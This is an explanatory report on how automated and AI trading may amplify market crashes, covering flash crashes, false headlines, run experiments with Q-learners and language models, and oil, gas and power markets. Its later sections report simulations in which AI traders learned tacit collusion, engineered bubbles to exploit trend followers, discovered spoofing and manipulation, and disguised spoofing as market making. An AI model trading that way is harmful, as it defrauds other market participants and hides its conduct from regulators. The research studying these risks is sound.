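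Flash crashes can happen without a large seller and outside quiet hours, though quiet hours probably make them worse. Bank of England staff compared daytime and night-time trading in sterling in the days before a flash crash in the currency. When the price range within a minute grew by 10 pips (a pip is a hundredth of a cent), the gap between buying and selling prices widened by 0.3 pips during the day and by 2.0 at night. The estimates are imprecise, but the night-time figure predicts the widening in the first minute of the crash fairly well and underestimates it after that.

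Trading pauses on CME were followed by opposite outcomes in 2010 and 2016. One likely reason is that E-minis trade only on CME and their prices move before those of American shares, so the 2010 pause stopped trading in the market where the fall was coming from. CME normally handles only 5–10% of sterling trading, so during its 2016 pause the rest of the market kept trading with one less price to refer to.

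Liquidity can also vanish suddenly without automation. The BIS points out that prices jumped and dealers withdrew in older markets where people traded by telephone. Automation has shortened the time in which this can happen from hours or minutes to seconds.

### False headlines in 2013 and 2025

Unlike these three crashes, two other episodes began with a false report that everyone received at once. In one, at 1:07 pm in New York on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to claim that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.9%, or roughly $136 billion in share value, within minutes, and recovered almost as fast once the AP and the White House denied the report.

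Many commentators blamed software that scans news for alarming words and sells before anyone can check the report. The speed of the sales makes this likely for at least some of them. But a person at a trading desk can also read a short message and sell within seconds, and no published inquiry appears to have matched the orders with the systems or people behind them. The sellers certainly reacted together to the same false signal, but similar algorithms are only a suspected cause.

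The second false headline, on the morning of 7 April 2025, sent prices up. Shares were falling steeply because of new American tariffs when accounts on X reported that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in the tariffs for every country except China. The report seems to have come from a misreading of a television interview with the economic adviser Kevin Hassett, who had not said this. The S&P 500 went from a loss of 4.7% to a gain of 3.4% that morning, and much of the rise came in the minutes after the headline. Shares dropped again after the White House called the report fake news.

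People were responsible for much of the claim's spread. The television channel CNBC put it on screen, and Reuters published it based on CNBC's broadcast. CNBC later explained that it had aired unconfirmed information while following the market's moves, so the price rise may have helped to spread the report that was causing it. A trading system that looked for confirmation would have found the claim on X, CNBC and Reuters, and might have counted them as three independent sources, although all three were repeating one mistake. Using different models at different firms would have helped little unless some of the models traced the claim back to the interview.

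The traders who bought on 7 April acted on false information, as in the example of the mistranslated speech about oil output, but their judgement of what a pause would be worth was not obviously wrong. When Trump did announce a 90-day pause two days later, the S&P 500 rose 9.5%. Trading systems that bought on 7 April would have passed a test of whether they respond sensibly to news.

### No documented case with AI agents

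As of early December 2026, no regulator or exchange appears to have publicly attributed a flash crash to AI agents. This is only weak evidence that AI agents have played no part in one, because exchanges can seldom link orders to models. American authorities took almost five years to charge Sarao over the 2010 flash crash, even though he was one person using much simpler software.

The systems that stopped quoting in 2010, 2014 and 2016 were fast and mostly rule-based, and language models are still too slow for that work. For now, a language-model agent is more likely to contribute to a flash crash by trading on a false headline than by withdrawing its bids.

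## Selling because others are expected to sell

An investor who knows that a headline is false may still have good reason to sell. If enough others are about to sell, an investor who waits could get a much lower price, face a margin call or find that a fund has too little left to pay out. Economists call this *strategic complementarity*, meaning that the more others sell, the more each investor gains by selling instead of holding.

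In much ordinary trading, when others sell a sound share, its price falls and an investor who can wait has more reason to buy. Complementarity, where selling by some investors gives others more reason to sell, arises when those who leave early impose a cost on those who stay.

### Four investors in one fund

Suppose four investors each own a $100 share of a fund that holds $400 of rarely traded bonds. The fund pays $100 to anyone who leaves today, but it has to sell $125 of bonds to raise that much quickly. The remaining bonds will gain 20% by the end of the year, and the investors who stayed will divide them.

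| Other investors who leave | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $120 | $100 |
| 1 | $110 | $100 |
| 2 | $90 | $100 |
| 3 | $30 | $80 |

An investor who expects the others to stay will stay too, because staying brings $120 and leaving brings $100. An investor who expects the other three to leave will also leave, because leaving brings $80, a quarter of the $320 the fund can then raise, and staying brings only $30. "All stay" and "all leave" are both stable because no investor can do better by acting differently alone.

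The bonds are equally good in both cases, and all four investors may know exactly what the bonds are worth. They leave only because they expect the others to leave, whereas people in an information cascade follow others because they think the others know something.

### Thirty AI investors and a sound fund

In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues put AI investors into a larger version of this fund. It had 50 investors, 30 of whom could leave early, and it again had to sell $1.25 of assets to pay out $1. Each dollar that remained invested grew to twice the fund's strength, which ranged from 0.4 to 1, so at a strength of 0.6 it gained 20%. Below 0.5, the investment loses money and everyone who can leave early should. Above about 0.77, an investor does better by staying even if the other 29 leave. In between, an investor does better to stay if the others stay and to leave if they leave,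 so both outcomes are stable.

One group of investors used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each investor kept a score for staying and a score for leaving at every level of strength. After each round, it moved the score for its latest choice a tenth of the way towards the actual payoff. These investors trained for 500,000 rounds and made random choices less often over time. The other group was 30 separate copies of the language model DeepSeek R1, which received identical descriptions of the payoffs and could not practise.

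In the basic version, the fund's return was certain. In another version, the fund doubled its money with a probability equal to its strength and otherwise lost everything. The average return was the same, so investors who care only about the average return should have behaved the same way in both.

| Fund's strength | Stable in theory | Q-learning, certain return | Q-learning, default possible | Language models, either version |
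|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | All leave | All leave | All leave | All leave |
| 0.5 to 0.77 | All leave or all stay | Leave below about 0.56, stay above | All leave | Split |
| Above 0.77 | All stay | All stay | Leave up to about 0.85 | All stay |

The Q-learners left sound funds because of how they averaged their results. At a strength of 0.8, a dollar left in the fund is worth $1.60 on average if everyone stays. If a learner's score for staying is $1.60, a default, which pays nothing, cuts it by a tenth to $1.44. Five defaults in a row cut it to $0.94, less than the $1 from leaving, and the learner starts to leave. The chance that any given five rounds all end in default is only about 1 in 3,000, but such a streak is almost certain over many thousands of rounds. From then on, the learner rarely stays, so its low score for staying is rarely corrected. Its departure also lowers the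 payoff for those who stay.

Psychologists and economists call this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove lid will avoid cold ones too. Later losses could also cause it. At a strength of 0.8, the learners first settled on staying and then drifted towards leaving, sooner if they gave more weight to their latest result. When losses were smaller, with investors recovering 75 cents on the dollar in a default, and the average return was unchanged, the learners no longer fled funds in which they should certainly have stayed.

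A firm could avoid much of this error by giving less weight to recent results or by continuing to experiment. It would have to train such a system in a simulator, because 500,000 daily decisions on real redemptions would take about 2,000 years. Firms with similar simulators could end up with systems that make the same error.

The language models compared average payoffs, so the possibility of default hardly affected them. They calculated almost exactly how many other investors would have to leave before staying was no longer worthwhile (20 at a strength of 0.6, for example), but disagreed about how many would leave. At 0.55, some models stayed because they expected the other investors to settle on the outcome that was best for everyone. Other models left because they expected investors to play safe, gave both choices equal odds, or prepared for the worst.

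Thirty copies of one model made different choices even with the same instructions and the least random setting. This is evidence against the simplest fear about model monoculture, that identical copies will all act alike, though it comes from a single model and three runs. Fewer copies chose to leave when the researchers removed all mention of funds and investing from the instructions. Anand and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes models more cautious about money. If so, a change in training could shift the behaviour of many agents at once.

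The researchers then hid the fund's strength and gave each model its own slightly inaccurate estimate. Every model now expected the others to leave if their estimates fell below a cutoff, and used a cutoff itself. The formula in *Ex Machina* puts this cutoff at about 0.57. The models' choices converged when the fund was clearly stronger or weaker than that. Near the cutoff, they still differed because their estimates fell on both sides of it. At a strength of 0.55, 14 stayed and 16 left.

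Private information usually makes trades more varied, as it did in the herding experiments with language models. In the fund, it gave the models a common way to predict one another. This makes their behaviour easier to forecast, but it also lets a small change in the fund have a large effect. If the estimates are accurate to within 0.01, theory predicts that nobody leaves at a strength of 0.59 and everybody leaves at 0.55.

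### Old weaknesses, faster crises

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) apply similar reasoning to the whole financial system in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*. They argue that crises have had the same underlying causes since the first modern one in 1763: heavy borrowing, a rush for cash under stress and a system too opaque to show where the losses are. In their account, AI amplifies these weaknesses. It lets firms conclude sooner that a crisis is coming and sell before others do, so a crisis that once took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours.

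In their model, each trader chooses to stay or run, and a crisis occurs if the share who run exceeds the system's strength. Staying costs c and pays b if there is no crisis. Human traders who try to run succeed with probability p, while AI traders always succeed. If AI traders make up a share m of the market, a crisis occurs whenever the system's strength is below a critical level:

Critical strength = (c/b) × [(1 − m)·p + m]

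Suppose c/b is 0.5 and p is 0.6. The critical strength is 0.30 with no AI traders and 0.40 when half the traders are AI. A system with a strength of 0.35 therefore survives in the first case and fails in the second, so in this model speed makes crises more frequent as well as faster.

The result depends on the assumption that AI traders can always sell their holdings. That is plausible when a few fast firms sell to many slow ones. When most traders are fast, they compete for the same bids, and the flash crashes showed how quickly bids can disappear. The model also leaves out fast buyers. Its claim about speed is therefore most convincing for markets where AI is common among sellers but still rare among potential buyers.

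By contrast, in a version of the model where all traders can leave equally easily, more accurate private estimates make the outcome all-or-nothing, because fewer traders flee a sound system and nearly all flee a weak one. The critical strength does not change. The language models with accurate private estimates behaved in much the same way.

The argument about common data is less certain. If public information is precise enough compared with private information, a run and calm can both be stable at the same level of strength, as in the four-investor fund. Danielsson and Uthemann assume that AI shifts the balance towards public information, since firms buy data from the same vendors and build similar models. But they also assume that AI sharpens private estimates, which shifts it back towards private information. Shimao found that a newer model gave slightly less weight to private estimates,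 which offers some support for an overall shift towards public information.

Common data may make a run possible, but they do not make it likely. The 30 language models all had the fund's exact strength, yet in the middle range some ran and others did not. To run together, they would also have needed the same expectation about what the others would do. A public event, such as a news report that investors are leaving, might create that shared expectation. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that even a small, coordinated piece of misinformation could set off a run.

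Their model also assumes that traders correctly anticipate how others will decide. The language models came close to doing so only when they had private estimates. The Q-learners had no beliefs about their rivals, yet they were the ones that abandoned sound funds. A run by AI systems may therefore come from a flaw in how they learned, even if they don't expect other investors to sell.

Danielsson and Uthemann add that firms will come to trust AI because it does well on routine decisions, and will then rely on it in a crisis, when it is least reliable because each crisis differs from the ones in its training data. They expect AI to reduce everyday price swings but make extreme ones worse. Both predictions are plausible, but their model covers a single decision and contains no prices, so it cannot show that trade-off.

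### Learning to hold back

The Q-learners' run left all of them worse off, but AI traders can also learn to act together in ways that benefit them at other people's expense. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, using Q-learning systems as a small group of speculators with private information about an asset's value. These systems traded with a market maker, investors who ignore news and others who trade at random.

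Speculators who compete hard worsen the price for one another. Suppose two of them know that a $50 share is worth $60, and every 100 shares they buy raise the price that both pay by $1. If each buys 250 shares, they pay $55 and earn $1,250 each. If one buys 375 instead, the price is $56.25, and that speculator earns about $1,406 while the other earns about $938. If each buys the amount that earns it the most given what the other buys, they buy about 333 shares each and earn about $1,110. Buying 375 shares instead of 250 would therefore bring an extra $156 once but cost about $140 in every later round in which they compete, so both do better by holding back if they expect many more rounds.

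The simulated speculators learned to hold back without any agreement or communication. Goldstein (2026) reports in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that whether and why they did so depended on the amount of random trading. When there was little, the systems could tell from an unusual price that one of them had traded too aggressively, and the others responded by trading aggressively too. The systems learned to hold back to avoid that punishment. When there was a lot of random trading, they could no longer tell from prices who had traded too aggressively. They held back anyway because they had given up large trades after bad luck with them, much as the Q-learners in the fund gave up staying. At intermediate levels, collusion did not emerge.

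This collusion makes prices less informative. It also reduces liquidity, so a forced sale by anyone else moves the price further. The collusion does not cause a wave of selling by itself, because the speculators trade less than they would if they competed.

### Planning a bubble for trend followers

AI systems that plan ahead may do more damage. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a newer study in which the speculators' algorithms consider how a trade today will change the market they face tomorrow. The simulated market also contains trend followers (momentum traders) and other traders who have limited means to bet against mispriced assets.

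Suppose good news raises a share's value from $50 to $52. The speculators all buy until the price reaches $54. Trend followers see the rise and push the price to $57, and the speculators sell to them. When the buying runs out, the price drops back to $52 and the trend followers bear the loss. After bad news, speculators can sell short, push the price below the share's value, and buy back from trend followers who sell as it falls.

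This is harder to sustain than holding back. Once the price is at $57, every speculator wants to sell before the others do. If one does so before a large bubble has formed, the others can do little to punish it. In the simulations, the planning algorithms overcame both problems with a combination of price triggers, again without communicating. When trend following was strong, they learned to create bubbles and then profit from the collapse, while algorithms that only reacted to past results did not.

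A planned bubble differs from a shared error because the speculators are right about what the share is worth. More accurate models could make them better at the scheme. Using models from different vendors might not prevent it either, because the systems coordinate through prices they can all see. The trend followers do make a common mistake, and they could be AI agents too. Lopez-Lira's agents, for example, kept following momentum instructions even when they lost money. Portfolio insurance also follows trends and would be another predictable target.

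Other research supports part of this account. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) found that a single learning system could discover profitable manipulation in a simulated market without being told how trades affect prices. It needed fairly little training data, provided that volatility was not too high. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a simulation in which a trading system whose only goal was to maximise profit discovered spoofing, as long as it could place and cancel orders. It describes another in which a model learned to disguise spoofing as ordinary market making. It is therefore quite credible that an AI trader could learn to manipulate a market by itself, but the claim that several would learn to create a bubble together still rests mainly on the simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji.

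Goldstein argues that these simulations are a good guide to real markets because algorithms, unlike human subjects, do not know they are in an experiment. But the simulated market is also artificial. Real speculators face changing conditions and new competitors, and their firms may replace a system that loses money before it learns to cooperate. The learning methods may differ too. Sangiorgi (2025), in *Deep Learning to Trade*, notes that most research on reinforcement learning in economics and finance uses a simple table of scores, as the fund's Q-learners did. Anand and colleagues cite studies that found unspoken collusion among more advanced learning systems and among language models that set prices, so the basic result does not depend on these tables. It is not known whether the result extends to planned bubbles in real markets, because trading records rarely show which algorithm placed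 an order.

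## Automated trading in oil and gas

Trend followers, whom the planning algorithms exploited in Dou's simulations, are an important group in real oil and gas futures markets. They usually trade by a fixed rule, alongside traders with quite different aims.

| Trader | Reason for trading | Usual role of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Producers, refiners and merchants | To fix a price for fuel they will sell or buy | People decide, and software may place the orders |
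| Swap dealers, mostly banks | To offset contracts sold to clients | Software often calculates the hedge |
| Trend-following funds, often called CTAs | To profit if a price keeps moving the same way | A rule decides and software places the orders |
| Index funds | To give investors a return linked to commodity prices | The fund trades on a published schedule |
| Fast trading firms | To earn small margins from quoting and arbitrage | Software does nearly everything |

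The latest official figures on automation appear to date from 2019, when the CFTC studied eight markets run by CME. According to Gizmodo, livestock was the only one in which less than 70% of trading was automated, so the share in energy was at least 70%. Econbrowser's *Oil prices and trading mechanics* quotes a 2011 Credit Suisse estimate that high-frequency and algorithmic trading made up about half of oil volume. The two figures may not measure the same thing. As with the figures for stocks, neither shows whether a person or an algorithm made the trading decision.

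### Why oil is not like a share

The owner of a share can wait years for its price to recover, but a crude oil contract expires. Whoever owns it then must take delivery of 1,000 barrels at Cushing, Oklahoma, a hub of pipelines and storage tanks. Most financial investors have nowhere to put the oil, so they *roll* their position by selling the expiring contract and buying a later one. Many of them therefore have to sell by the same date each month, whatever they think of the price.

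Storage normally keeps oil prices for different delivery months close together. If June oil costs much more than May oil, a trader can buy in May, fill a tank and sell in June, which narrows the gap. When the tanks are full, nobody can do this, and the May price can fall far below the June price.

Supply and demand also respond slowly to price. Suppose a 10% rise in the oil price cuts consumption by only 0.5% within a month and raises output by 0.5%. If a war removes 3% of supply, the price has to rise by about 30% to close the gap. A large move in the oil price can therefore be an accurate response to a fairly small loss of supply, which makes amplification harder to identify in oil than in shares.

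### Three trend rules and one fall

Suppose oil's closing price rises by $1 a day, from $70 on the first day to $77 on the eighth. Three funds each own 1,000 contracts. Each fund owns oil while the latest price is above the average of earlier closes, and bets on a further fall when the price is below it. To switch from owning oil to betting on a fall, a fund must sell 2,000 contracts, 1,000 to close its existing position and 1,000 to go short.

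| Closes in the average | Average on day nine | If oil closes at $75.50 | If oil closes at $73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last three | $76 | Sells | Sells |
| Last five | $75 | Holds | Sells |
| Last seven | $74 | Holds | Sells |

If oil slips to $75.50, then $75.00, then $74.50, the three funds sell on different days. If it drops straight to $73, they all sell on the same day, for a total of 6,000 contracts.

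One fund's sale can also push the price past another fund's threshold. Suppose the funds act on live prices and each fund's sale lowers the price by 80 cents. A fall to $75.50 makes the three-day fund sell, which takes the price to $74.70. The five-day fund then sells and takes it to $73.90, and the seven-day fund takes it to $73.10, so the original fall of $1.50 has grown to $3.90.

This can happen even if the funds use different models. They all use the same public price, and a long rise puts nearly all of them in long positions, whatever period they average over. Real funds dampen the effect by changing positions gradually and spreading their money over dozens of markets. They are also short after a long fall, so they have to buy to take their profits.

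### Crude oil on 5 May 2011

A stop-loss order resembles a trend rule with a single threshold. On Thursday 5 May 2011, traders blamed such orders for what was then the largest fall in crude oil prices within one day. Brent, the international benchmark, had traded above $120 a barrel for a month. *What really triggered oil's greatest rout* (Schneyer, 2011) reported that it dropped by almost $13 at one point. American crude fell 9%, to below $100, according to *Crude market volatile in early May* (Fletcher, 2011).

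The European Central Bank signalled that day that it would not raise interest rates soon, and the dollar rose by nearly 2% against the euro, which makes oil more expensive for buyers outside the United States. GlobalCapital's *Extreme volatility* also cites disappointing American employment data and rumours about Greek debt, and says that stop-loss and algorithmic selling sped up the fall.

Some large oil consumers thought $117 was a bargain and bought. By the end of the day they were down millions. In Schneyer's account, the price kept falling through levels at which traders had programmed automatic sales, and each round of sales pushed it down to the next level.

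The fast firms may have behaved differently. Reuters' *Oil crash pits floor veterans versus computer algorithms* reported that a trader at one algorithmic firm said it had traded normally all day without changing its risk settings, and that few floor veterans blamed algorithms for the fall. These accounts are compatible with a cascade of stop-loss orders, because people set the trigger prices in advance and software only executes the orders.

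All of this evidence is testimony, and no regulator appears to have published order records for the day, so the size of the stop-loss selling is unknown. The fall also took hours, and part of it was probably a sensible response to a stronger dollar and a weaker economy, although energy prices rebounded the following week.

### Natural gas on 8 June 2011

The fall in natural gas prices a month later looks much more like a malfunction. Benzinga's *Natural Gas Drops 8% in Minutes* reports that the price dropped roughly 8% within minutes at about 7:40 on a Wednesday evening and was back in its normal range by 7:50. The Market Oracle's *Flash Crash Takes a Bite of Natural Gas* (2011) notes that the trading floor had been closed for more than five hours. The report of unexpectedly high gas inventories that lowered prices that week did not come out until the next day.

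Eric Scott Hunsader of the data company Nanex guessed that the trades came from "an algorithm running backwards", in a comment reproduced in *An algorithim running backwards in natural gas* (2011). CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* provides stronger evidence of a possible cause. One firm had mistakenly left an automated system running unattended in the July gas contract until the next morning. The firm had tested the system for over a year but had not designed it for periods of low liquidity.

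A system that should have been off was therefore active in that market that night. It is a plausible cause of the episode, though only a record of its orders around 7:40 could confirm this. If it was the cause, one unattended program and a nearly empty order book were enough to produce the episode, without any correlation between firms.

In 2010, a new algorithm at the trading firm Infinium sent up to 3,000 buy orders a second and caused a brief surge in oil prices. Fox Business' *High-frequency trade sparks flash fires in commodities* puts the firm's loss at a million dollars. Outsiders often cannot identify the cause of a sudden price move. After Brent fell sharply in September 2012, the explanations included a typing error, a runaway program, stop-loss orders and one very large sale by a hedge fund. The Fiscal Times' *When Oil Prices Drop in a 'Flash'* (2012) found that nobody seemed to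 know which was right.

### Below zero on 20 April 2020

On 20 April 2020 the price of American crude for May delivery fell below zero for the first time, so sellers paid buyers to take the contract. The CFTC's interim staff report *Trading in NYMEX WTI Crude Oil Futures Contract* (2020) is the source for the times and prices, except for the noon price, which comes from *Closing Pressure, Predatory Trading, and the Negative Price of Oil* by Ge, Kang and colleagues.

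| New York time | May contract, per barrel |
|---|---|
| Sunday, 6:00 pm (session opens) | $17.73 |
| Monday, noon | about $10 |
| 2:08 pm | $0 |
| 2:28 pm | −$39.55 |
| 2:29 pm (lowest price) | −$40.32 |
| Settlement, 2:30 pm | −$37.63 |
| Tuesday's settlement, at expiry | $10.01 |

The June contract closed on Monday at $20.43, according to *Black to Negative* (2020). What happened was therefore largely specific to a different contract, which had one day left to trade.

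Scarce storage is the usual explanation for the negative price of the May 2020 WTI contract. The pandemic had reduced demand, and oil exporters had agreed a record production cut that would not start until 1 May. The tanks at Cushing were 76% full, and companies had already leased most of the remaining space. *The Negative Pricing of the May 2020 WTI Contract* (Fernandez-Perez, Fuertes and Miffre, 2022) cites an estimate that the open contracts covered six times as much oil as the unfilled space could hold, compared with about 1.5 times for neighbouring contracts.

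That ratio overstates the number of owners who were stuck. According to *Negative oil prices put spotlight on investors*, options on the gap between the May and June prices effectively offset many of the open contracts. But unusually few of the contracts belonged to producers and merchants, who can often take delivery. On the day before expiry, they typically held 52.5% of the purchased contracts that large traders reported, compared with 14.7% on 20 April.

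Bank of China had sold its retail customers a product linked to the oil price and had bought futures to hedge its exposure. Zimbidis and Sircar (2026) recount in *Negative Oil & Nickel Squeeze* that the bank had to sell those futures that day.

Zimbidis and Sircar model the contract price as a weighted average of the price that would hold if everyone could take delivery and the exit price, at which stranded owners, who cannot take delivery, can get out. If the oil is worth $15, the exit price is −$40, and the exit price has a weight of 0.6, the contract trades at 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × (−40) = −$18. A lower May price makes it more expensive to switch to June, which lowers the exit price and therefore the May price again. The model shows how the price can be negative when the oil still has value. It takes the size of the imbalance as given, so it cannot show how many owners were actually stranded.

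### Trading at a price that does not exist yet

The other explanation involves *trading at settlement* (TAS). Two traders agree during the day to trade at that afternoon's settlement price, plus or minus up to 10 cents. The exchange calculates that price from trades between 2:28 and 2:30 pm. TAS suits funds that promise their clients the settlement price, and Bank of China used it.

Trading at settlement also tempts traders to push the settlement price down. Suppose a trader agrees at noon to buy one contract at the settlement price and sells another directly at $10 a barrel. If the settlement price is −$37.63, the trader gains $47.63 a barrel, or $47,630 on the contract. The trader's own direct sales help lower the settlement price, and owners stranded with contracts take the other side of the purchase at settlement because they have to sell.

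By the afternoon, so many owners wanted to sell at settlement that there were not enough buyers within the 10-cent limit. Traders exchanged 11,568 contracts at the largest permitted discount or premium, compared with 164 in all of 2019. Bank of China could not sell all its contracts this way and had to sell the rest in the ordinary order book near the close.

Ge and colleagues try to separate the two explanations. Their regression measures selling pressure using open contracts and oil inventories, and predicts a price of about $7. Their theoretical model produces a price of around −$40 once it includes traders who exploit settlement orders. They conclude that this exploitation was the main reason the price went so far below zero.

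Fernandez-Perez and colleagues give more weight to storage and treat settlement trading as an aggravating factor. Neither estimate is conclusive. The pressure to sell on 20 April was four standard deviations above its average, so the $7 figure is an extrapolation far beyond the usual range, and the −$40 comes from a model fitted to the episode it explains. But the timing suggests that settlement trading played a large role. The price fell by almost $40 in the 20 minutes before the settlement window and was back above zero by 8:04 that evening, although the tanks were no emptier. Without the storage shortage, however, there would have been far fewer desperate sellers to exploit.

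The CFTC's staff did not identify a root cause or judge whether any trader had broken the rules. The method had a precedent. In 2012, the trading firm Optiver settled CFTC charges that it had tried to move oil settlement prices in 2007. Its staff had nicknamed their rapid-fire trading tool the "Hammer". Software can help with such a scheme, but a person can also plan one.

### What automation contributed in 2020

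The CFTC's staff sorted about 500,000 transactions by type of trade and trader, but not by whether software or a person had placed the order. Their figures do show liquidity disappearing. Only about 8,000 May contracts changed hands directly after 2:00 pm, 14% of the day's total. In the two settlement minutes, traders adding, changing or cancelling orders changed the order book 1,157 times, compared with 22,077 on the previous Friday.

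Some software was also unprepared for a price below zero. CME had warned firms earlier in April and offered them a system for testing negative prices. The software of Interactive Brokers, a large broker, still could not process them, so some of its customers could not trade. If many firms' programs assume that oil prices are always positive, a negative price could remove buyers just as a shared risk limit does.

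The exchange's automatic controls paused trading in the May contract for two minutes whenever the price moved 15% within an hour, which happened more than 30 times. In the E-mini crash of 2010, a five-second pause had been enough for buyers to return. The two-minute pauses in oil attracted few buyers because a buyer needed either storage or a willingness to risk holding the contract overnight and selling it on its last day.

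The sellers acted at the same time mainly because they had the same deadline and nowhere to store oil. Automation may have made the fall faster and deeper, but there is no published evidence that it was the main cause.

In a note republished by Fuels Market News, the American government's energy agency suggested that few companies dealing in physical oil had paid negative prices. But the damage extended beyond speculators. Ge and colleagues cite a study which found that oil producers shut wells at higher rates if their sales contracts followed the American benchmark.

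### Do the funds amplify energy prices?

Many commentators blamed the 2020 collapse in oil prices on index funds, especially the United States Oil Fund, the largest fund of its kind. Fernandez-Perez and colleagues tested this with daily data from October 2008 to June 2020. Changes in the fund's holdings did not predict later changes in the price or volatility of the contracts it traded, and their correlation with same-day price changes was only 1.5%. The fund's practice of rolling its contracts before expiry also did not widen the price gap between contract months.

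In earlier studies, Irwin and Sanders found no harmful effect of index funds, and Brunetti and colleagues linked hedge funds' trading to lower volatility. Singleton, however, found that investors' flows helped to predict oil prices around the 2008 boom and bust, although Hamilton and Wu later reported that the relationship did not hold in newer data. Basak and Pavlova showed in a theoretical model that funds judged against a commodity index can raise both prices and volatility. In simulations by Ge and colleagues, more index money makes the negative price worse.

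These findings may conflict less than they seem to. Index funds publish their roll dates, so other traders can have money ready. Miller thought the portfolio insurers of 1987 should have given traders the same chance. Advance notice helps a seller when many buyers compete for the order. But on 20 April 2020 few traders could take the other side, and the same predictability attracted traders who profited from pushing the price down. Daily data would also miss a fall that reversed within hours.

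There is less evidence on trend-following funds. On 31 March 2020 the May contract's average daily return over the previous 50 days was −2.11%, below the −0.56% threshold for the lowest 5% of such averages since 1983. Funds using almost any trend rule would have been betting on a fall. Fernandez-Perez and colleagues infer that these funds were buying to close those bets as expiry approached, which would have slowed the collapse. The inference is reasonable given the signals, but they did not observe the funds' trades.

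### Headlines from the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The Middle East conflict of 2026 has repeatedly given oil traders shared signals. Oil rose above $113 on 30 October after Iran said four vessels had been hit in the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf (International Business Times, *Oil tops $113 as Iran reports four vessels hit*, 2026). On 10 November, prices fell further after President Trump signalled a pause in strikes on Iran (IBTimes UK, *Oil Prices Extend Losses as Trump Pauses Iran Strikes*, 2026).

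Such moves do not show whether software or people were trading. The threat to supply was also real, so these reversals are much weaker evidence of a shared error than the rebound after a false headline is.

Traders placed as much as $7 billion of bets on falling oil prices in March and April just before major announcements by Trump, according to Reuters' *Oil-Price Bets Ahead of Iran War News Totalled $7 Billion, Reporting Shows* (2026). This figure, the best available on trading flows, is evidence against headline-reading software as the cause, because the traders bet before the headlines were published. The timing raises the question of whether some traders knew what was coming, but it does not show whether they used algorithms.

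There is less evidence for claims about trend followers. MacroBusiness' *Oil explodes, implodes* (2026) described Brent and diesel futures soaring on a Friday in October, for fear of attacks over the weekend, and crashing when trading resumed. It added that CTAs "have room to run", meaning that trend-following funds could still add to their positions. This is a commentator's forecast, and there seem to be no published measurements of these funds' oil trades during the conflict. According to Becker's *‘Think like a farmer’* (2026), the Dutch fund manager Transtrend got through the Hormuz shock by staying diversified and "knowing when to stop calculating", which suggests that human judgement still has a place at a firm known for rules-based trading.

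Official assessments are broader. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, says that known weaknesses amplified some market moves while spillovers between markets stayed limited, but its main examples are government bonds and hedge fund borrowing. CME requires traders to mark each order as manual or automated, so it could measure how much of the trading in the minute after each Hormuz headline was automated, and whether those automated orders were mostly buys or mostly sells. No such figures appear to be public.

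## Power markets and equipment that responds to prices

A power grid can store very little energy, so generators and batteries have to supply what customers are using at every moment. If customers use more than is being supplied, the difference comes from the energy in the generators' spinning rotors, which slow down. This lowers the grid's frequency, which is normally 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz), in Europe. A surplus raises it. If the frequency drifts too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage, and grid operators may have to cut off customers to stop a fall.

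No market can agree a new price every second, so companies trade in advance and the grid operator corrects whatever is left.

### Day-ahead, intraday and balancing markets

A wind farm is forecast to produce 100 megawatts (MW) from 14:00 to 14:15 the next day, or 25 megawatt-hours (MWh). By that morning the forecast has dropped to 80 MW, and the wind farm actually produces 76 MW.

| Market | When | How the price forms | What the wind farm does |
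|---|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead | The day before | An auction covers every period of the next day | Sells 25 MWh |
| Intraday | Until shortly before delivery | Mostly continuous trading in an order book | Buys back 5 MWh |
| Balancing | During delivery | The grid operator pays for reserves, and their cost sets the price | Pays for the missing 1 MWh |

The price in the last row is the *imbalance price*, which a participant pays or receives when its actual supply or use differs from its schedule. *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information* (Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb, 2026) gives an example of how an operator might calculate it. If the operator calls on 10 MW of fast automatic reserves at €100 per MWh and 40 MW of slower reserves at €200, the weighted average is €180, while a formula based on the most expensive reserve gives €200. In Belgium, the balancing price reached −€15,000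 per MWh on 6 April 2026, according to *“Strange” prices rattle Europe's power markets*, a podcast from the energy news service Montel. At such a price, a company with surplus power pays heavily for every surplus MWh it delivers.

Most European countries apply the same imbalance price to shortages and surpluses. Only three still use separate prices, according to a report by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's grid operators. Under a single price, a company with 1 MWh too much while the grid is short earns the €180 that the wind farm pays. This gives companies a reason to depart from their schedules on purpose when doing so helps the grid, a practice known as *passive balancing*.

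Some grid operators encourage passive balancing. TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, publishes imbalance prices in near real time so that companies can decide whether to help balance the grid. Tolstrup and colleagues point out that this practice brings in equipment that is often cheaper but cannot take part in the formal reserve markets. They also warn that companies may overcorrect, because each decides alone how much to help.

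### Who trades power by algorithm

Algorithms have spread in power trading partly because wind and solar output is hard to predict, and algorithms help traders adjust their positions at the last minute. The Dutch competition and energy regulator ACM interviewed and surveyed traders for a 2024 study, which it summarised in *Use of algorithmic trading on the energy market has increased strongly*. A growing number of firms own no power stations, serve no customers and earn their income solely from algorithmic trading.

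Most of the algorithms in ACM's study followed rules with settings chosen by traders, though self-learning algorithms were slowly appearing. Participants thought algorithms could make prices more accurate and trading easier, but some also mentioned the risks of volatility and manipulation. ACM describes "robot battles", in which two algorithms react to each other and their orders may give a false picture of supply and demand. The study relies on what traders said about their own systems, and ACM did not check their answers.

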